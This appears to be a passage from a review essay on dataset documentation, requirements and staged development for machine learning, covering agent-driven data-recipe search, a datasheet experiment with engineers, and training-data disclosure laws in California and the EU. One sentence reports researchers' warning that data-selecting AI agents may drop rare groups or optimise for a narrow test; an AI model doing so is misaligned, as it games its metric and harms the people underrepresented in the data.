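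For driving systems, maintenance becomes the main activity. Developers collect cases that a deployed model got wrong, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again, in a loop known as a data flywheel. The loop corrects only the mistakes that people or programs detect. On the forum, moderators would see every false alarm because it would land in their queue, but they would see missed abuse only if a member reported it. A detector retrained only on these corrections could gradually become too lenient.

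Two other proposals address requirements and plans that are written down but not put into practice. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 205 academic works and 69 sources from industry and elsewhere. It recommends setting data requirements for every phase from collection to deletion, and revising or removing any ethical requirement that nobody can check. For example, "The detector must treat all members fairly" would have to become something like "false alarm rates in any two sections differ by at most three percentage points". The new version is easier to enforce but covers much less, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some values are hard to measure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors a scheme for scoring whether a team has decided who will store, update and eventually retire its dataset and, separately, whether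 a working system for this exists.

### From "decisions matter" to "use stages"

The experiments showed that data decisions can change models a great deal, but that alone doesn't mean people should make those decisions in five stages. That conclusion also requires that people can often recognise a good decision before they train a model, and that writing decisions down leads to better ones with a reasonable amount of effort.

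The first claim is true of some decisions. A careful person could have predicted that mixing X-rays from two sources would give a model a shortcut, or that annotators who never see a rule would label differently from those who do. Other decisions had effects that surprised the experts, such as when removing academic papers from the pretraining data raised scores on academic questions. Staged planning is most promising for predictable mistakes, and the plan should include an experiment for the rest.

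The second claim, that the documents improve the data itself, is harder to judge. Hutchinson and colleagues believe it, but they also write that the costs and benefits need more empirical study. Their case for accountability doesn't depend on either claim. A record of who chose cost as the label, and why, would have helped an auditor of the hospital tool even if writing it had not changed the dataset.

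Requirements may also be hard to write in advance for machine learning generally, because people often use it when they can't write down exact rules. If the forum's owners could define abuse precisely, a programmer could turn the definition into code and nobody would need annotators. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) cites the software researcher Kästner's view that a trained model is itself a kind of requirements specification, based on the training data, so the specification comes after the examples.

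This is a good reason not to expect a complete definition at the start. But R1 to R3 specify what the labels are for, whose judgement counts and how much error the owners will accept, rather than defining abuse. A model can't learn any of these from the comments. The trouble in the gaming section supports both sides. The owners discovered what they meant by abuse only by looking at examples, as Kästner's view suggests, but they noticed the gap because they had written down a standard and somebody had tested it.

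### Trial and error

A team could also skip the planning, try many versions of a dataset and keep the best. Testing data recipes at small scale makes this practical for pretraining, and AI agents can now run the search. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with questions about images, average scores were still rising when they extended the search from 10 attempts to 50.

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth et al., 2026) applied the idea to a pool of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA had already curated. An agent wrote a program to select about 2.6% of the documents. The system trained small models on a sample of the selection, which took about ten minutes, and reported the score to the agent, which then tried again. Each search had 200 attempts. The best program chose a third of its documents at random and the rest by variety of wording, predictability, length and text density.

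Meng and colleagues measured prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. With models of 125 million weights, the agent's selection scored 0.9475 and a random selection scored 0.9484. Both beat three methods designed by people, which scored between 0.9550 and 0.9954. The test documents came from the same curated pool as the selections, which favours a random selection because it resembles the test. With models of 1.3 billion weights, the agent's selection was no better than a random one (0.7065 against 0.7055). Its gains on benchmark questions weren't statistically significant at any model size.

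Even a much more successful search would need a goal. Meng and colleagues ran separate searches for better text prediction and for better benchmark scores, and got different programs. In the smallest models, the program from the benchmark search led to worse text prediction (0.9529) than a random selection did. An agent can't decide which result matters more, so somebody has to choose what to measure. That choice is a requirement even if nobody writes it down. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove rare groups or optimise for a narrow test, and they recommend that somebody review an agent's dataset before using it.

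Trial and error also works only when attempts take little effort and do little harm, and when failures show up quickly. The forum can't ask its annotators to label 10,000 comments 200 times. A hospital can't test labels on patients to find out which one harms the fewest. In such cases a team needs to rule out bad options before it tries them. A long design document would be a waste of time for a web filter that an agent can test in ten minutes.

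Written reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a search. In one version of Kang and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to write an observation backed by evidence, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each attempt. The share of attempts based on concrete evidence rose from 57% to 91%, but the average best score fell from 33.7 to 32.9. The instructions also told the agent to make the smallest possible change, which may have kept it from trying bolder changes. The agents in *CALIMEM* nearly always did better when they kept notes and predicted their scores, so the effect probably depends on what the agents have to write.

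### Web-scale data

Many of the lifecycle's practices suit datasets that people assemble by hand. Nobody can consult experts about every document in a dataset of 553 million, or write a diary entry for each one that a filter rejects.

The lifecycle applies to decisions, and a huge dataset doesn't necessarily involve more of them than a small one. Its makers can record the reason for each part of their data recipe in a few pages. A written requirement to preserve tables, for example, would have given a team a reason to compare text extractors before processing the whole web. Testers can check many such requirements on a random sample. Hutchinson and colleagues add that some companies feed new data to their models continuously, so there is no finished dataset to inspect. The requirements then have to become automatic checks that alert the team when the data drifts.

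Search by agents creates a different gap in the record. The code of the *AutoData* program specifies exactly which documents it selects, but the only reason for any particular number in the code is that a program containing it scored well. The agent's makers could tell an auditor nothing more about why the program passed over short documents.

The objection is strongest concerning the people in the data. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that those who assemble a dataset from websites often cannot identify the writers or ask for their consent. They would have to answer many of a datasheet's questions with "we don't know". That answer helps anyone deciding whether to use the data, but it doesn't help the people who wrote the text.

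### The cost of paperwork

Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets will always take time, and that they may expose a company to legal risk or reveal its secrets. Egele and colleagues report that teams often see documentation as optional and leave it until last. Lu and colleagues observe that programmers also neglect documentation when they are making changes quickly. A diary written from memory after the project ends loses most of its value, because people forget the reasons for their decisions first.

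How much time to spend on the requirements and design documents depends on how much work a mistake would waste. If three annotators each spend 20 seconds on each of the forum's 10,000 comments, labelling takes about 167 hours. Documents that take 16 hours to write then save labour on average if they lower the chance of having to relabel everything by more than about ten percentage points. That seems plausible for a first dataset on a contested subject like abuse. For 300 comments, which take five hours to label, writing the same documents would take longer than relabelling everything, so the owners would do better to write half a page and start.

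Software can do some of the work. *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (2025) lists 24 standard requirements for medical tables and provides a program that checks some of them before anyone trains a model. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) log the hypothesis, code change, score and any crash for every attempt, because they read this history before making the next attempt. Keeping such a log takes almost no effort, and it records each decision when it is made.

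Gebru and colleagues, however, oppose automating datasheets, because they want the questions to make people think about what they are doing. Both views can be right about different documents. A program is more reliable than a tired employee at recording which comments the forum's team removed on 12 March, but it can't decide whether meeting R3 justifies losing some abuse from spammers.

The legal risk is harder to remove. Keeping internal documents separate from public ones protects trade secrets, but a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. A manager might therefore prefer that nobody write down "we may lose some abuse posted by spammers". That can be a rational choice for the company, but it gives the people the detector affects a reason to want the record. They have little say unless a customer, a regulator or a law requires the company to keep one.

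## Whether documentation and staged development help

In their 2021 proposal, Hutchinson and colleagues wrote that documentation can affect how well people understand a project, how managers make decisions and how much time a team spends or saves. They added that researchers still needed to measure these effects for datasets. They expected the biggest benefit during maintenance, when the people who built a dataset have left or forgotten what they did. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), an older and less cautious proposal for a standard summary of a dataset's contents, promised that such labels would "increase the overall quality of AI models".

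Documentation can improve a model only if somebody writes it, a reader notices a problem, and the team fixes the problem in a way that helps. Often nobody writes it. In July 2022, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, hosted 6,758 datasets, of which only 1,925 (28%) had a non-empty documentation page, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from a datasheet. The study calls current documentation "largely ad hoc and myopic". Studies cited in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) found that documents are often inconsistent or incomplete, and that organisations give people little incentive to write them.

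### An experiment with a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps its readers notice ethical problems. Twenty-three machine learning engineers got 171 photographs to consider as training data and a brief from a fictional jewellery chain, which wanted a program to detect faces in its stores and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately made the set of photographs unbalanced, so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people.

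Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone spent about 25 minutes working out whether and how to use the photographs, thinking aloud as they went. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
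|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one engineer who never mentioned a problem was also the only one who had a datasheet and didn't read it.

The difference between seven of 11 and four of 12 is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have spoken up anyway, a random split would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. A study would need about 40 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% threshold.

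The engineers' comments while reading are better evidence that the datasheet had some effect. Four of the seven first mentioned a problem while the datasheet was on the screen. Two of them raised privacy when they reached the statement that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication. Another engineer joked through most of the document, then read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Datasheets can evidently be useful even when the answer to a question is "no".

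However, the datasheet mentioned the imbalance and the doubt about consent, so engineers who read it didn't have to find those problems themselves. Boyd had also filled it in carefully, using information from the real dataset's makers and some invented details, whereas real datasheets often have gaps, as the evaluation of 25 datasets from NeurIPS found. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when the engineers may have been unusually alert to race and policing. And someone can notice a problem without mentioning it, perhaps because it doesn't seem relevant to the task.

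All 12 engineers without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, five of them only when Boyd asked directly. A manager who asked about ethical problems might therefore get much of the benefit of a datasheet with far less work. Boyd makes a similar suggestion but recommends asking at irregular intervals, because Boyd expects that people would habitually answer "no" to a question asked at every meeting.

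The engineers who noticed the imbalance also disagreed on how to fix it. Four wanted the photographs to match the stores' customers or locations, four wanted equal numbers from each group, two wanted to match the population of the United States, and one wanted to match the population of criminals. Two wanted whatever mix would make the model about equally accurate for everyone. Two engineers considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, though one dropped the idea after remembering that facial features differ too. Before anyone could choose among these targets, the client would have to decide what the program should achieve. That decision belongs in a requirements document, since it can't be found in a datasheet for someone else's photographs.

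### The missing trial

Boyd's engineers didn't build anything, so the experiment can't show whether datasheets lead to better models. Other trials of documentation didn't test this either. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an experiment in which adding detailed model cards, which describe finished models, moderately increased downloads. People may download a well-described model because the description helps them find what they need, or just because it looks more professional. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a controlled experiment with 16 people on a tool for writing model cards, but the experiment compared the documents they produced, not their models.

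No known trial has given some human teams a datasheet, a set of data tests or a staged process, let others work as usual, and compared the resulting models. The closest is an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which a reminder about biased data helped, but most engineers who also received a paper of advice didn't follow it. Length may also discourage people from reading datasheets. Three of Boyd's participants opened the datasheet, commented on its length and turned to something else, although all three came back to it when they had questions.

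Researchers have run such trials on AI agents, with the mixed results described earlier. Agents are easy to test because a researcher can run the same one many times. But the case for documentation depends partly on the fact that people resign, forget why they removed the spam, or avoid writing down something embarrassing, which agents don't do.

A trial with people would be expensive because each team would have to build its own dataset, and the researchers would need test examples that no team had collected or labelled. The benefit that Hutchinson and colleagues expect most, easier maintenance, might not appear until years later, when a new employee has to work out why a dataset contains so few short comments. For now, the claim that staged development improves models rests mainly on software engineers' experience and on examples of mistakes that earlier planning might have prevented.

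### Two disclosure laws

Two laws have since required many developers to publish some documentation. California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers can give ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing.

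The law covers systems released since the beginning of 2022, including free ones. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, though it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission began enforcing this rule in August 2026.

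Neither requirement would have applied to most of the systems in the audits described earlier, because the hospital tool, the face classifiers and the models for reading chest X-rays were not generative or general-purpose.

Researchers can treat these laws as a natural experiment, but any effect on the models themselves would be hard to detect. California's law applied to nearly all the leading developers at once, leaving no similar group to compare them with, and those developers changed their models in many other ways during 2026. An effect on what companies publish should be easier to detect, because the law directly requires publication.

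Two studies provide baselines for such a comparison. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) examined AI systems that had caused public concern and found that developers published little about their data. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), the Index found that training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how companies acquire it and what its characteristics are. If later editions show that companies disclose more about these subjects, the laws will be one likely reason. But the Index measures disclosure, so a company could improve its position without changing its data.

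### What developers have published

OpenAI's summary under the California law lists broad groups of sources: publicly available material from the internet, data from partners, synthetic data, and data from users and human trainers. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. Because the summary groups data across OpenAI's systems, a reader can't use it to compare the training data of two models, let alone explain why they behave differently. Popular AI reports that the summary from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also lists broad groups. Orr points out that OpenAI's summary doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work is included, and calls such statements "transparency theater", a phrase borrowed from the law professor Evelyn Douek.

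Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that the laws require the wrong kind of information for many of their goals. They distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it, which can mean seeing all of the data, seeing a sample, or checking whether the dataset contains a particular document. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular drawing needs that last kind of access. An accurate summary might mention a website where the drawing appeared and the years of collection, but the illustrator could then only suspect that the drawing was used.

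Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a summary is true. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so its failure to repeat a book doesn't prove that the book was missing from the training data. Outsiders can't learn whether people consented to the use of their data, or how much the annotators earned, by questioning a chatbot. Shen and colleagues expect that false statements about such things may come to light only if annotators, data vendors or customers complain. Outsiders find it especially hard to establish that a list is complete, because they have to guess what might be missing before they can test for it.

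Copyright holders at least know which works to look for. In a case against Meta in September 2026, plaintiffs pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the chance of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. These plaintiffs could challenge the list in court, but someone reading a vague summary on a company's website has no comparable way to demand more.

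California's law sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition, and its Justice Department has requested money to do so.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies have practical reasons to publish as little as possible. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that documentation takes time, carries legal risk and can reveal secrets. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* adds that describing terabytes of data in an accessible way is an unsolved research problem. The legal risk is considerable, since *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) counts more than forty pending lawsuits against AI producers over copyright and other claims. A developer that names a collection of books in its summary may give a future plaintiff evidence to sue.

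xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has gone to court to block California's law. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, it argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The company compares its training data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredient label, according to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*. The state also argues that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

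On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued, finding that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law still applied. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, and the constitutional questions remain open.

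Not all free-speech advocates have taken xAI's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting transparency laws on the grounds that large companies control what the public can learn about systems that are becoming part of everyday life online.

The ingredient comparison fits the text of the law fairly well. Developers have to name their sources, but the 12 topics don't include the proportions of a data recipe or the exact threshold of a filter. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual source that a company spent years finding, but much less so for "public internet data". The same details that make a summary more valuable to competitors make it more useful to researchers, so leaving out proportions and thresholds protects a company's recipe but also leaves outsiders unable to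 explain much about the model.

### Contents without reasons

Orr, who had earlier interviewed dataset makers with Crawford, argues that people who want to challenge a dataset mainly need to know how and why its makers included some things and left out others, which a longer list of contents wouldn't show. For example, AI companies have to decide which pages their web crawlers collect first and how the crawlers find new ones. Research suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions, but a summary that lists "web pages" doesn't show them. Orr adds that existing documentation tends to turn an improvised process into a tidy story after the fact, so readers can't see that the makers could have decided differently.

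This is a good argument about accountability, but people don't always need to know the reasons for a decision to find its faults. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the hospital tool's cost label without knowing who had chosen it, and anyone who knew the sources of the COVID-19 X-rays could have predicted the shortcut. In both cases a specific description of the contents was enough. The published summaries are far less specific, so their failure so far is weak evidence that more specific ones would fail too.

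California's law also requires some reasons already, since developers must explain what the data does for the system and why they cleaned or processed it. But a true answer can reveal almost nothing. A company could write that it filtered web pages "to improve quality" without mentioning that it had tried three thresholds and knew that the strictest one removed most pages with tables. If a law required fuller reasons, companies could invent respectable ones afterwards, the practice Orr objects to. A diary written during the work, as the lifecycle recommends, would be more credible but riskier to publish.

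Authorities could read such records without making them public. The AI Act takes roughly this approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 of the Act is much closer to the lifecycle than the separate requirement for a public summary of training content. It requires developers to manage their data according to the system's purpose, which includes attending to design choices, labelling, assumptions, possible biases and gaps. They must document this for the authorities but don't have to publish it.

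These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others. Between those dates, developers of some high-risk systems will have to meet the requirements and others won't, which could give researchers the comparison group that California's law lacks. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two deadlines apply to different kinds of system and many companies will prepare early. To learn whether the rules improve models, researchers would need to start measuring errors in both groups before December 2027.
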